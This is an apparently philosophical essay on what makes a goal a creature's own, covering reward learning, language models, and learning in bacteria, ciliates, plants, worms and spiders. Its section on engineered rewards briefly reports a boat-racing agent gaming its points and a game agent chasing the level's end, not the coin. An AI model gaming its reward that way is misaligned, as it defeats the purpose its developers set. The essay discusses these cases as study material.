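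Molinaro and Collins admit that their view can become circular, since goals determine what is rewarding and rewards help determine which goals people choose. For a single creature, though, this process unfolds over time and begins with things that are good or bad without any learning, such as food for a hungry animal. These starting points probably include more than bodily needs, since monkeys will spend a long time on mechanical puzzles for no external reward. Earlier successes then give value to new goals, and creatures can work out by planning which further goals would serve these. People also adopt goals from those around them.

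This helps explain how the mathematician can want a proof that nobody has ever had. She has never been rewarded by that proof, but she has enjoyed solving other problems, and she may have learned from colleagues that this theorem matters. Once the proof has value for her, every lemma that brings it closer can reward her too. Like the rats that had not tasted the sugar again, she is working for something based on an estimate of its value, and she may find that it isn't worth much to her once she has it.

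## Desirable for whom

Hungry rats will work for water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no calories. The drink is good by the rat's own standard, but it doesn't relieve the rat's hunger. So "desirable for itself" can mean either that a consequence is desirable by the creature's own standard or that it leaves the creature better off. The two usually coincide, since animals that liked what harmed them tended to leave fewer offspring.

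A creature can pursue something that is bad for it, as happens in addiction. A heroin user may go to great lengths for a dose that is ruining him. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a limited time each day to press one lever for food or another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some rats chose the stimulation so often that they starved. It is hard to believe that these rats had no goal in pressing the stimulation lever, so a goal apparently need not be good for the creature that pursues it.

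A parent who dies pulling her child out of a river gets what she wanted. Some philosophers hold that getting what one wants is what makes a life go well, and they could say that the rescue was good for her. On that view, the two readings would coincide for any creature with desires. But Derek Parfit described someone who meets an ill stranger, wants the stranger to recover, and never hears of him again. If the stranger recovers, the desire is satisfied, but it is difficult to see how this makes the person who had it better off.

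When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed stinger catches in the skin, and she dies of the injury from pulling away. The sting protects the colony but is bad for the bee. Whether it is desirable by her own standard depends on whether she has one that applies here. If scent and movement simply trigger the sting, it is neither desirable nor undesirable by her own standard, because she has none that applies.

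The evaluation condition concerns how good a creature expects an outcome to be, so it requires only the first reading. The ownership condition might still require the second, if a standard is the creature's own because of some connection with the creature's good.

### A marble that does someone good

In what he calls the value diagnosis, Bedau proposes that marbles and pendulums lack goals when their settling is of no value to anything. Water running downhill need not benefit anyone, but a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a steam engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine.

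Bedau tests this by adding a benefit and changing nothing else. In one example, an animal keeps its balance with an organ consisting of a marble-like object in a bowl. In another, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble rolls exactly as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system. He argues that the greater complexity of the whole system doesn't make the difference, because a solar system full of moons and comets could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would have a goal.

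Shrimps have an organ much like the one Bedau imagines. Grains of sand rest on sensitive hairs in a small chamber and press on whichever hairs are lowest. In 1893 the physiologist Alois Kreidl got shrimps to take up iron filings in place of sand when they moulted. When he held a magnet above them, they turned upside down. The magnet was only pulling the filings, while the shrimp was trying to stay upright. Bedau's wording allows for this, since he calls the marble part of a goal-directed system. But in his other example the goal belongs to the person measuring the surface, so a benefit shows that a goal may be involved but not whose it is.

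According to Bedau, for something to be good for a thing, the thing must have interests of its own that don't depend on what anyone else values, and whatever is good for it must promote those interests or be part of them. By this standard water is good for a plant. Water is in the plant's interests, even though the plant has no attitudes and so presumably takes no interest in it. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water to keep going, but the water isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex can't be better or worse off.

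Most people would agree with him about both, but he leaves the explanation to a theory of value that he doesn't supply. That explanation is hard to give, because the plant and the vortex would each disappear without water.

Bedau answers the worry that values are not part of the physical world. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott held that observers project value onto things, so no good or evil would remain if all consciousness vanished. Bedau replies that goals and values could still be linked. If observers project values, they project goals too, and if living things really have goals, they really have interests. He also points out that the goodness in question isn't moral. Water is good for a plant because it makes the plant healthier, and botanists can investigate that. He also thinks the distinction between facts and values is too unclear to refute anything.

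The reply about plants is the most helpful, but it assumes that being alive is good for the plant. A botanist can show that water keeps a plant alive, just as a physicist can show that water keeps a vortex spinning, but calling only the first result a benefit requires that assumption.

Some philosophers would say that a thing's good depends on its natural end. Combining this with Bedau's view risks a circle, because goals would be explained by what is good, which would itself be explained by goals. Bedau answers that nobody has to combine the two theories, that the details might prevent a circle, and that concepts can be informative even if they depend on each other. People can understand what a goal is without noticing that it involves value. That may be so, but a circular account would not help anyone unsure whether the vortex had interests.

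A benefit that nothing assesses can give a trait a function, but it can't make a creature pursue that benefit. After a splash, a pond's surface becomes level again, which suits the insects that walk on it. The pond's behaviour is plastic and persistent, and it benefits something, but the pond isn't trying to hold up insects. Bedau claims only that value is part of what a goal requires, so he can add that the benefit must help to explain the behaviour. Past benefits to ancestors can do this through natural selection. But for a benefit to guide a creature during its own life, something in the creature has to register it. A family asleep in a room filling with carbon monoxide would benefit greatly from leaving, but their bodies mainly monitor carbon dioxide, so they sleep on.

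### Where a standard might come from

#### Self-maintenance

The philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out in 1966 that an organism, unlike a stone, persists only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings, and dies if this activity stops. On this view, the organism's own activity gives it something to lose, and therefore a standard of better and worse that no one else has to supply.

Staying alive is all or nothing, though. A bacterium with enough food for ten hours and one with enough for ten minutes are both alive, and self-maintenance alone gives us no basis for saying the second is worse off. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo added a requirement he called adaptivity. An adaptive organism distinguishes changes that bring it closer to the limits of its survival from those that take it further away, and it acts to reverse the dangerous ones. If it dies when its energy reserve reaches zero,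 for example, it must respond while the reserve is low and falling.

This could explain the difference between the plant and the vortex. Many plants close the pores in their leaves when water runs short, while a vortex does nothing to keep itself going. A candle flame is more like the plant, because it melts its own wax and draws in its own air, but it burns in much the same way when the wax is nearly gone.

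Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, extend the idea from bodies to behaviour. They compare a habit to a river, which deepens its bed as it flows and so keeps flowing there. A single self-sustaining habit resembles a parasite more than a subject. A standard appears only when many habits depend on each other, so that carrying out one can help or endanger the rest. This fits the addict well, since his drug habit keeps itself going while it destroys his work, friendships and the other activities that made up his life.

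Barandiaran and Rama also require failure to have consequences for the one who fails. Infants of about ten months who have found a toy several times in one place often still reach there after watching someone hide it in another. Barandiaran and Rama see a conflict between a habit of reaching and the goal of getting the toy. Infants often look towards other people straight after the mistake, and some give up in frustration. By contrast, a robot that stops after completing its instructions may be indifferent to whether it succeeded.

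The hardest cases for this approach are parents who die saving their children and Pacific salmon, which swim upstream to spawn and then die. Neither the rescue nor the spawning maintains the creature that does it. Barandiaran and Rama could say that the rescue is consistent with the parent's whole way of life. But that changes the standard from continuing a way of life to being consistent with it, and the new standard does not obviously help with the salmon.

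#### Selection history

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead tied functions to past natural selection. This explains how a heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump. It also allows for functions that are hardly ever fulfilled. In Millikan's example, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though nearly all of them fail.

Selection also accounts easily for the salmon and the bee, since their ancestors' relatives benefited. It gives a poor account of a couple who use contraception. Their behaviour fails by the standard of what selection favoured but succeeds by the standard of what they want, and what they want is surely their goal. The rat drinking saccharin raises a similar problem. Its liking for sweetness presumably evolved to lead it to energy, but saccharin gives it none, and as far as anyone can tell the rat is not after energy.

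Butlin suggests that standards of success can come from an individual's own history of learning, as well as from selection among its ancestors. Like selection, learning preserves what had certain effects and changes what did not. In his view, a glacier interacts with its surroundings but can't do so well or badly, because no history of selection or learning explains what it does.

#### Learned preferences

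This suggests a third source, the creature's own learned preferences. Using them gives the right answer for the couple, and for a rat that has found out which foods it likes.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a harder case. He wants the drug, but he also wants this desire to stop moving him to act. He learned the preference himself, yet it feels foreign to him. Since he is still trying to get the drug, it would be better to say that he has a goal he rejects than that he has none. One could add that a goal is fully his own only if it fits with his other evaluations, as Barandiaran and Rama's remarks on parasitic habits suggest.

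Learned preferences also can't be the only source of a creature's standard, since they start from inborn needs such as hunger. If a standard were a creature's own only when the creature had learned all of it, nothing would have a goal.

### A reward chosen by an engineer

In reinforcement learning, engineers give a program points for certain results, and it learns to do whatever brings in the most points. Butlin argues that such programs can have goals, partly because they come to favour actions that no one rewards directly, as his video-game player does.

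Suppose a program can turn left at a junction for 2 points, which ends the game, or turn right for nothing and enter a room where its next move earns 10. After each move it corrects its estimate of what the move was worth, *Q*, using the error

R + γ·Q′ − Q

*R* is the reward the program has just received, *Q′* is its estimate for the best move available next, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at zero, and let the program correct half the error each time. The first trip to the right leaves the estimate for turning right at 0 but raises the estimate for the move in the room to 5. On the second trip, the estimate for turning right rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, which is already more than turning left can ever be worth. Over many trips it approaches 9, a value nobody chose, although the engineer did choose the reward of 10.

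Butlin notes that he is not trying to capture psychologists' distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habits. A program with only stored values would not meet the evaluation condition. Other programs also learn what each action leads to and compare possible futures before they act. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that these programs may reasonably be said to act for reasons. They are the better test of ownership because they have a good chance of meeting the other two conditions.

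The obvious objection is that the engineer sets the program's standard. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes such programs as efficient at achieving explicitly specified goals, and treats even moral good and evil as "further user-specified goals" that an engineer can write into the reward. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), van Lier and Muñoz-Gil make a similar complaint about a Mars rover and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold can't decide whether to predict them, whereas a cat can decide whether to push a glass off the table.

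But the cat did not choose its standard either. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil themselves say that it isn't up to a cat whether it eats catnip, and the same goes for feeling hunger or pain. Evolution set these standards, yet they are still the cat's, so a standard can belong to a creature even if it came from outside.

Breeders chose sheepdogs that were keen to herd because this served the breeders' own purposes, but the dogs themselves want to herd. This is a problem for anyone who answers that evolution has no purposes of its own, and that one can only borrow a standard from someone who has it.

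A program's standard can also conflict with what its makers wanted. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI described a program they had trained on a boat-racing game. Hitting targets along the course earned points, and the program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets, which scored more than finishing the race. The researchers wanted it to race, but it pursued points, or perhaps targets.

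An agent's goal may not lie in its reward at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) treats the idea that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal as a dogma. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) explores an alternative in which the goal comes first and shapes both how the agent describes the world and what it finds desirable. On that view, the question about ownership would be who set the goal rather than who wrote the reward.

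The rat still differs from the program in having a good of its own. If an engineer turned every reward into a penalty and retrained the program, it would learn to lose as readily as it had learned to win, and it would be no worse off. When Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats a powerful new reward, the rats starved, and they were worse off because the reward had not changed what was good for them.

What ownership adds therefore depends on the reading. On the first reading, it adds little to the other two conditions, once they require a creature to learn from its results and to judge what it expects. A thermostat fails those conditions no matter who sets the dial, and a program that meets them will pursue the same things whether or not its designer approves. On the second reading, ownership excludes the program, but it would also exclude the rats' pressing if every goal had to be good for the creature.

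A defender could compromise by requiring that the creature have a good of its own, without requiring that each of its goals serve that good. The rats, the addict and the parent would then have goals, and the program would not. This gives the answers many people want, but the requirement doesn't help explain behaviour, since an outcome devaluation test could give the same result for the program as for a rat. There would have to be some other reason for adding the requirement, perhaps the moral weight of interests.

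### Two simulated animals

Ownership also requires an owner, and a collection of parts may not be one. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) studied this with simulated animals that evolved in a simple world. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right. An animal had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid those three units wide. Its brain had at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four others in between. She ran 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animals that never made a mistake.

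Two of these perfect animals had different kinds of brain. In one, signals ran only from the sensors towards the motors, while in the other, two of the elements in between also affected each other. An observer could describe the behaviour of either equally well by saying it was trying to catch small blocks.

Albantakis considered whether information inside the brain could show if the goal meant anything to the animal. A researcher can measure how much the inner elements reveal about the blocks beyond what the sensors currently show. But the researcher has to decide which features of the world to look for, and the brain does not always use the information that a researcher can extract.

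She turned instead to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. Its central measure, Φ, is roughly the information a system loses when divided at its weakest point. The one-way brain has a Φ of zero because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. Albantakis calls this brain a cascade of switches, with no boundary except where an observer draws one. In the other brain, the two linked elements have a Φ above zero and form a small unit with its own boundary.

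She does not claim that this unit has goals. It has at most three mechanisms, and she thinks a system would need an enormous number to have goals of its own. Integration also did not help in this world, since only 6 of the 13 successful populations evolved loops. In a harder world, where the animals had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, they evolved more integrated brains. When a task requires memory, a brain with loops can do it with fewer parts, though a large enough one-way brain could in principle do any task.

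That last point limits what we can learn about goals from Φ. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used the same point against theories of consciousness that depend on loops, arguing that no experiment on behaviour could support them. Albantakis could answer that she is asking what the system is, not what it does, much as gold's atomic number makes it gold. But the atomic number also explains how gold behaves, whereas these two animals catch the same blocks despite differing in Φ. Neither animal learns during its life, so neither meets the learning condition, and the standard for both came from the selection rule that Albantakis wrote. At most, integration identifies a system that could have a standard of its own.

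In later work, also from 2019, Bjørn Juel, Albantakis and colleagues traced the causes of such animals' movements back through time. How far those causes lay inside the animal, rather than in its latest sensor input, depended on its sensors and the task it had evolved for. This comes closer to what people mean when they say an action was the animal's own. But an inner cause may be only a memory of where the last block was, rather than a preference about blocks.

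### Networks that have stopped learning

Engineers usually stop adjusting the weights of a neural network, the strengths of its internal connections, before they release it. Language models are an example. They first learn to predict the next word in existing text. Butlin denied in 2022 that this training makes them agents, for the same reason as with AlexNet. Many language models then go through reinforcement learning. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a form of it in which the model attempts proofs and programming problems and receives a reward when its answer passes a check.

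A network with fixed weights can still meet the learning condition, just as a rat does after it loses the ability to learn. Butlin holds that a system trained by reinforcement gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of its outputs.

Copying complicates this. A company may run thousands of copies of a model, most of which have never received a reward. They resemble the rat that appeared by chance beside a lever, except that their match with a trained original is not a coincidence, and the original's results explain their behavior. If the results must have occurred in the individual's own life, we have to decide whether the copies share a life, and the rat example doesn't settle that.

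A model with fixed weights can also change its behaviour during a task. It receives a growing record of what it has already tried, so when one command fails, it can try another. One could check for learning by comparing two copies, as with the two animals in the box, though anything a copy learned in this way would last only until someone cleared the record.

It is harder to establish whether such a model evaluates expected outcomes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that behavioural tests alone work poorly with vague goals, uncertainty and situations involving several agents, so it also looks inside models for representations relevant to the goal. Albantakis's warning applies here too, since finding such a representation doesn't show that the model uses it. A stronger test would be to change the representation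 and see whether the model acts differently, much as poisoning the food changed what the rats did.

After release, the model receives instructions but no reward, though earlier rewards still affect it. *How to Count AIs* traces a model's goals to its training data, several kinds of reward, the developer's and the user's instructions, and its surroundings, and concludes that such a system is "surely best described as having its own goals". The number of sources doesn't by itself support that conclusion. If a thermostat is set to the average of six people's preferred temperatures, the standard it follows still isn't its own, even though none of the six chose it.

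Better evidence would be a network that kept pursuing something nobody had asked for. In 2021 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a small example. They trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level, then tested it with the coin somewhere else. The program often ran past the coin to the end. The researchers had rewarded it only for getting the coin, so if reaching the end was a goal at all, it was not one they had chosen. But the program may only have had a habit of running to the right. To find out, one would have to make the end of the level worth avoiding and see whether the program still ran there.

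## Bacteria, plants, worms and insects

The ownership condition is easier to apply to living things than to programs, because no engineer decides what is good for a bacterium or a wasp. The other two conditions, learning and evaluation, are harder to apply. A bacterium finds food, a pea plant finds light and a wasp stocks a burrow, and an observer could describe each as pursuing a goal. On the learning-and-evaluation account, that description is literally true only if some of what the creature does depends on what such behaviour led to earlier in its life, and some depends on how good the creature expects an outcome to be.

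### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. While its motors turn one way, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When a motor reverses, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a roughly random direction.

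The cell cannot steer towards food, but it tumbles less often while conditions are improving. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked individual cells in three dimensions and found that runs towards an attractive chemical lasted longer than runs away from it. Even a small difference is enough to move a cell up the gradient. Suppose a cell swims at 20 thousandths of a millimetre per second, always straight up or straight down the gradient, and that its runs last 1.5 seconds on the way up and 1 second on the way down. Each pair of runs moves it up by 10 thousandths of a millimetre and takes 2.7 seconds, including two tumbles. At that rate it climbs a millimetre in four and a half minutes.

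To tell whether the concentration is rising, the cell needs some record of what it was before. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*. They rapidly mixed the bacteria into a stronger or weaker solution of an attractant, so that the concentration changed but was the same on every side of the cell. After an increase the bacteria hardly tumbled, and after a decrease they tumbled constantly. In both cases they soon went back to normal. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg found that *E. coli* in effect compares the last second with roughly the three seconds before it.

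The record is chemical. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme whose signal makes the motors reverse. When an attractant binds to the receptors, the signal weakens and the cell tumbles less. Meanwhile, other enzymes add small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors or remove them. More tags strengthen the signal, so after some seconds they cancel the attractant's effect.

In a simplified version, let *s* be the effect of the attractant at this moment, *m* the effect of the tags, *a* the cell's tendency to tumble and *a₀* its normal tendency:

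a = a₀ + m − s

m′ = (s − m)/τ

The second equation makes *m* follow *s* with a delay of about τ seconds. The first makes the cell tumble less when *s* is greater than *m*, that is, when there is more attractant now than the tags record. If *s* rises by *g* every second, *m* settles at *g*·τ below it, and the tendency to tumble stays *g*·τ below normal for as long as the rise lasts. If the concentration stops changing, *m* catches up and the cell tumbles at its normal rate, however much attractant there is.

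The tags change what the cell does next, as hunger does in an animal, but not the rule that connects tags and attractant to tumbling. After the cell has spent a few minutes back at the old concentration, no trace of the change remains. The cell also responds the same way whether or not its own swimming caused the change. Macnab and Koshland's bacteria responded to a change made by a mixing machine as they would have to swimming up a gradient.

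Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* announces research in which bacteria stored memories across generations and adapted their behaviour to changing environments. But the learning condition requires a record of what the cell's own behaviour led to, and a cell can carry a useful record of past conditions without one.

As for evaluation, Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use, and that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swim towards it. This resembles the rat that drinks saccharin, but a rat will avoid saccharin if it falls ill after drinking it. Nothing in the mechanism above could change which chemicals attract a bacterium according to how they had affected it.

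The way *E. coli* finds oxygen is better evidence of bacterial evaluation. It relies partly on a sensor that responds to the cell's own energy-producing chemistry, so the cell adjusts its swimming to its own condition. This comes close to what Di Paolo meant by adaptivity. But the cell is still reacting to its current condition and doesn't estimate how good it would be to reach the oxygen.

### Escalation and habituation in single cells

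*Paramecium*, a much larger single cell that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, gets past obstacles in a similar way. According to *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”*, it backs away for a fraction of a second, swings its front end round and swims on. A stronger stimulus makes it back up for longer and turn further. The new direction is close to random, so the cell may need several attempts to get past.

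The trumpet-shaped pond organism *Stentor roeselii* can respond to irritation in more than one way. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described repeatedly irritating one that had anchored itself. At first it did nothing, then it bent away, changed the beat of its hairs, contracted, and finally let go and swam off. He ruled out fatigue as the cause and argued that "after experience the organism reacts in a more effective way than before".

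Later researchers could not reproduce this, and specialists stopped believing it. But Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* that the failed attempt used a different species of *Stentor*. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena tested the right species, with tiny plastic beads as the irritant, and saw much the same hierarchy. Individual cells often skipped or repeated steps, and the choice between contracting again and letting go looked like a fair coin toss. The 2021 review says this work vindicated Jennings. Gunawardena co-wrote that review, so its verdict isn't independent, though the mistake about the species is clear regardless of who points it out.

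The sequence would count as purposive under Tolman's early definition, since the acts vary until the irritation stops. It is less clear whether the cell learns, because a fire alarm that chirped, then wailed, then called the fire station would also respond differently to the same smoke over time. The cell would meet the learning condition if it let go sooner today because letting go had ended the irritation yesterday. An experimenter would also have to check that cells whose irritation had ended regardless of what they did showed no such change.

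A related species, *Stentor coeruleus*, contracts when someone taps its dish but gradually stops responding if the taps continue. A contracted cell can't feed, so it would lose feeding time by reacting to every harmless tap. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* describes an experiment that gave 1,200 cells two rounds of 60 taps, separated by a break of some hours. During the break the cells largely recovered their readiness to contract, but they lost it faster in the second round than in the first, so some trace of the first round had persisted.

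Nobody yet knows what the memory trace consists of. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that stop the cell from making proteins speed up habituation, contrary to their effects in animals. This is weak evidence against the idea that single cells and animals inherited the same memory mechanisms, which Gershman and colleagues find attractive.

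The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is also a single cell, though it has many nuclei and can spread across a dish. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes experiments in which slime moulds had to cross a bridge of jelly laced with bitter quinine to reach food. Over five days they became less averse to quinine. They remained as averse to caffeine as before, and moulds that had got used to caffeine still avoided quinine, so the change was not due to fatigue or a general loss of sensitivity. The change persisted after a mould fused with a genetically identical one.

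This mould is better known for solving mazes. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* describes how, in a maze with oat flakes at both exits, it withdrew from the dead ends and left only the shortest connection between the flakes. This needn't involve learning, because the mould's tubes grow thicker where more fluid flows through them and shrink where less does, which is enough to favour short routes. Its response to rhythm is more like learning. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes a 2008 experiment in which slime moulds came to anticipate regular puffs of cold, dry air. But the puffs came whatever the mould did, so it could not have been learning the effects of its own behaviour.

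### Can a single cell be conditioned?

People who think single cells can do more than habituate usually cite associative learning. The psychologist Beatrice Gelber did the fullest experiments on this, which she began publishing in 1952.

*Paramecium* eats bacteria, so Gelber coated a wire with bacteria and dipped it into a culture of the cells for 15 seconds. She did this on every third trial and used a clean wire on the others. After training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before, and more than in an untrained group. In a second experiment, cells exposed only to a clean wire showed no such change. She later found that trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark, and that the effect could last for 12 hours.

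A *Paramecium* can divide twice in three hours, so the cells that clung to the wire at the end of Gelber's longer experiments were descendants of the ones she trained. The learning condition refers to what happened in the creature's own life, and it isn't obvious how that applies to something that reproduces by splitting in two. One could treat the line of cells as a single individual, but then it would be hard to say why a memory that bacteria pass on to later generations shouldn't count as learning too.

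Her critic Donald Jensen thought the training had changed the water rather than the cells. He found many more bacteria near the wire than further away, and hungry cells might have gathered there for that reason alone. Gelber replied that she stirred the culture between trials and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she did. Two other researchers then repeated her experiment and got the same result, but the effect vanished when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial.

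Jensen's side took this to mean that the stirring had dispersed leftover food. Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that it broke the link between wire and food, much as free pellets weaken a rat's lever pressing. This seems unlikely, because rats learn about free pellets over many presses, and the *Paramecium* cells were stirred only once. The psychologist James McConnell objected more simply that a well-trained rat might also fail to run a maze after being shaken. Nobody had checked what stirring alone does to the cells. A cleaner test would be to rinse the trained cells, move them to fresh fluid and offer them a new wire.

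Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber's experiments, though limited, convincingly demonstrated conditioning, but a safer conclusion is that her critics did not refute her.

In a 1979 experiment on *Paramecium*, a vibration came before an electric shock, and the cells began to avoid the vibration. They could apparently remember the association for at least 24 hours and distinguish a tone of 300 hertz from one of 500. The usual worry about such experiments is that shocks make cells more reactive to everything. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says the experiment didn't rule this out. Gershman and colleagues say it included a control in which vibrations and shocks came at unrelated times, and the cells in that control did not learn. If they are right about the control, this experiment is better evidence of learning than Gelber's, though other experiments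 with shock or heat found no learning.

Amoebae normally crawl towards the negative side of an electric field. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues, 2019) reports that after a period with a food-like chemical on the positive side, many of them crawled towards that side when the field was applied without the chemical.

In 2026 Samuel Gershman's laboratory at Harvard studied conditioning in *Stentor coeruleus*. Refractor, which covered the work before peer review, quotes him as saying that there was no earlier evidence of associative learning in this organism. According to Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*, the researchers gave the cells a weak tap, then a strong one a second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over ten pairs, contractions after the weak tap became more frequent at first,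 then less frequent. Cells given only weak taps showed no such temporary increase. But this comparison doesn't show how strong taps affect a cell's general readiness to contract, so the important comparison is with cells that get the same weak and strong taps at unrelated times.

If all these results hold up, they would show that single cells can link one event with another, as the pigeons did when they pecked at a lit key. But the cells' own behaviour would have made no difference to what followed.

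Experiments on escape come closer to the learning condition. From 1911 onwards, researchers put *Paramecium* into narrow tubes and found that it got faster at turning round or swimming out, which looks like repeating what worked. In 1994, however, D. J. Hinkle and David Wood tested *Stentor* in tubes with the exit at the top. The cells increasingly swam downwards, just as they did when the exit was at the bottom, so they weren't learning the way out.

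### The pea in the maze

*Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) reported conditioning in garden peas. Young plants grew for three days in a Y-shaped maze with a fan and a light at the top. For some plants, the wind came before the light from the same arm, and for others from the opposite arm. The researchers then ran the fan without the light. They reported that trained plants tended to grow toward the wind if the light had come from the same arm in training, and into the other arm if it had come from the opposite one. The fan did not affect which way untrained plants grew, they reported.

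Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, followed the same protocol with more plants and with assessors who did not know which training each plant had received, but did not reproduce the result. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that his set-up was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel compared the two set-ups in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* and argued that the differences could not explain why he had not reproduced the result.

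Reviewers disagree about the pea result. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* accepts it as a demonstration, whereas *Debunking a myth* cites a survey of earlier experiments on association in plants, which found some positive results but no replications. The pea result can't carry much weight until an independent laboratory replicates it. Even then, it would not meet the learning condition, because the light came on during training whichever way the plant was growing.

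Plants might do better on evaluation. The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas, who defines intelligence broadly enough to include flexible growth during a plant's lifetime, points to dodder, a parasitic plant that winds round other plants and feeds on them. In 1992 Colleen Kelly reported that when she tied dodder stems to hawthorns, they were more likely to coil round well-nourished hosts and to grow away from poor ones, before taking any food from them. Dodder thus responds to a sign of how good the host will be, much as a bacterium responds to a sugar. A dodder stem would be doing more than this if it avoided a kind of host on which it had previously done badly.

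### Nematodes

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 nerve cells in its most common form. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes an experiment in which worms went through a T-shaped maze five times with food in one arm. In five more trials without food, they still tended to choose that arm. Mutants that make little dopamine behaved normally while the food was there, but chose that arm less often once the food was gone.

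The worm's choice of arm affected whether it ate, so this is closer to instrumental learning than the experiments on ciliates were. It would be useful to know whether the worm had learned to make a particular turn or had become attracted to something about the arm.

Worms can form associations. Isoamyl alcohol normally attracts them, but they are less attracted to it after smelling it while they have no food. *A PDMS–Agar Hybrid Microfluidic Device for the Investigation of Chemical–Mechanical Associative Learning* describes worms that grew up on a chip where an attractive chemical surrounded a field of tiny columns. These worms were later more likely to go to the columns than worms from an ordinary dish. But the control worms had never encountered columns, so familiarity could explain the difference.

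The worm can mistake some harmful bacteria for food because of their smell, but worms that have been infected learn to avoid that smell. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is hard for field theory to explain, because the theory attributes an animal's direction to something outside it. The bacteria and their smell are the same as before, and only the worm's response has changed.

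So the worm's experience changes what it later approaches. This meets the evaluation condition in the loose sense, but perhaps not in the strict one, because the illness may simply have made the smell repellent, as the oysters became repellent to the diner. To test whether worms judge an expected outcome, researchers could teach them to turn left for one food and right for another, make one of the foods repellent to them outside the maze, and then return them to the maze with no food in it.

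### Wasps, spiders and flies

In the familiar story about the digger wasp *Sphex*, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check the nest. While she is inside, an observer moves the cricket a few centimetres. She comes out, drags it back and goes in to check again, and she repeats this each time the observer moves the cricket. Fabre moved the cricket forty times. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless repetition.

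Keijzer points out that Fabre repeated the experiment on wasps from another colony, and after two or three interruptions they took the cricket straight in. Most later writers left out this flexible behavior, and philosophers have used Fabre's wasps for decades to illustrate rigidity. The wasps in the other colony may have learned from the results to drop a step that kept failing, though the colonies may also have differed from the start.

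The ethologist Gerard Baerends found a mixture of the two in a related digger wasp, *Ammophila*, which looks after several nests at once. In the morning she visits her nests without bringing prey, and what she finds there determines how many caterpillars each larva gets that day. She adjusted her hunting if Baerends changed the contents of a nest before this visit, but not if he changed them afterwards, even though she went back into the nest with every caterpillar.

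*Sphex* may also misjudge what a burrow is worth. Two females sometimes stock the same burrow without knowing it, and fight when they meet. In 1980 Richard Dawkins and Jane Brockmann reported that how long a wasp kept fighting depended on how much prey she had brought herself, not on how much the burrow contained. This resembles the mistake people make when they finish a bad film because they paid for the ticket. But a wasp might be unable to tell how much the other has contributed, in which case her own share is the best estimate she has of the burrow's contents.

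The jumping spider *Portia*, which hunts other spiders, gives the clearest evidence of learning from results. In 2001 Robert Jackson and colleagues put spiders on a small island in a tray of water, from which they could try to escape by leaping or swimming. The researchers decided in advance which method would work, and used small waves to carry the spider onwards or back to the island. Spiders usually repeated their first choice if it had succeeded and tried the other if it had failed. Since the researchers assigned success arbitrarily, neither instinct nor the layout of the tray could explain the difference.

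*Portia* also plans routes. In 1997 Michael Tarsitano and Jackson let spiders see prey from the top of a platform. To reach it, a spider had to climb down, lose sight of it, and walk to one of two poles, only one of which led to the prey. Spiders chose the correct pole more often than the wrong one, even when they first had to walk away from the prey. Their success may come partly from a simple habit of visually following an unbroken path back from the prey, so it doesn't prove that the spider imagines its journey like the man in the burning hotel. But the route was new to the spider, which settled on it before success could have reinforced it.

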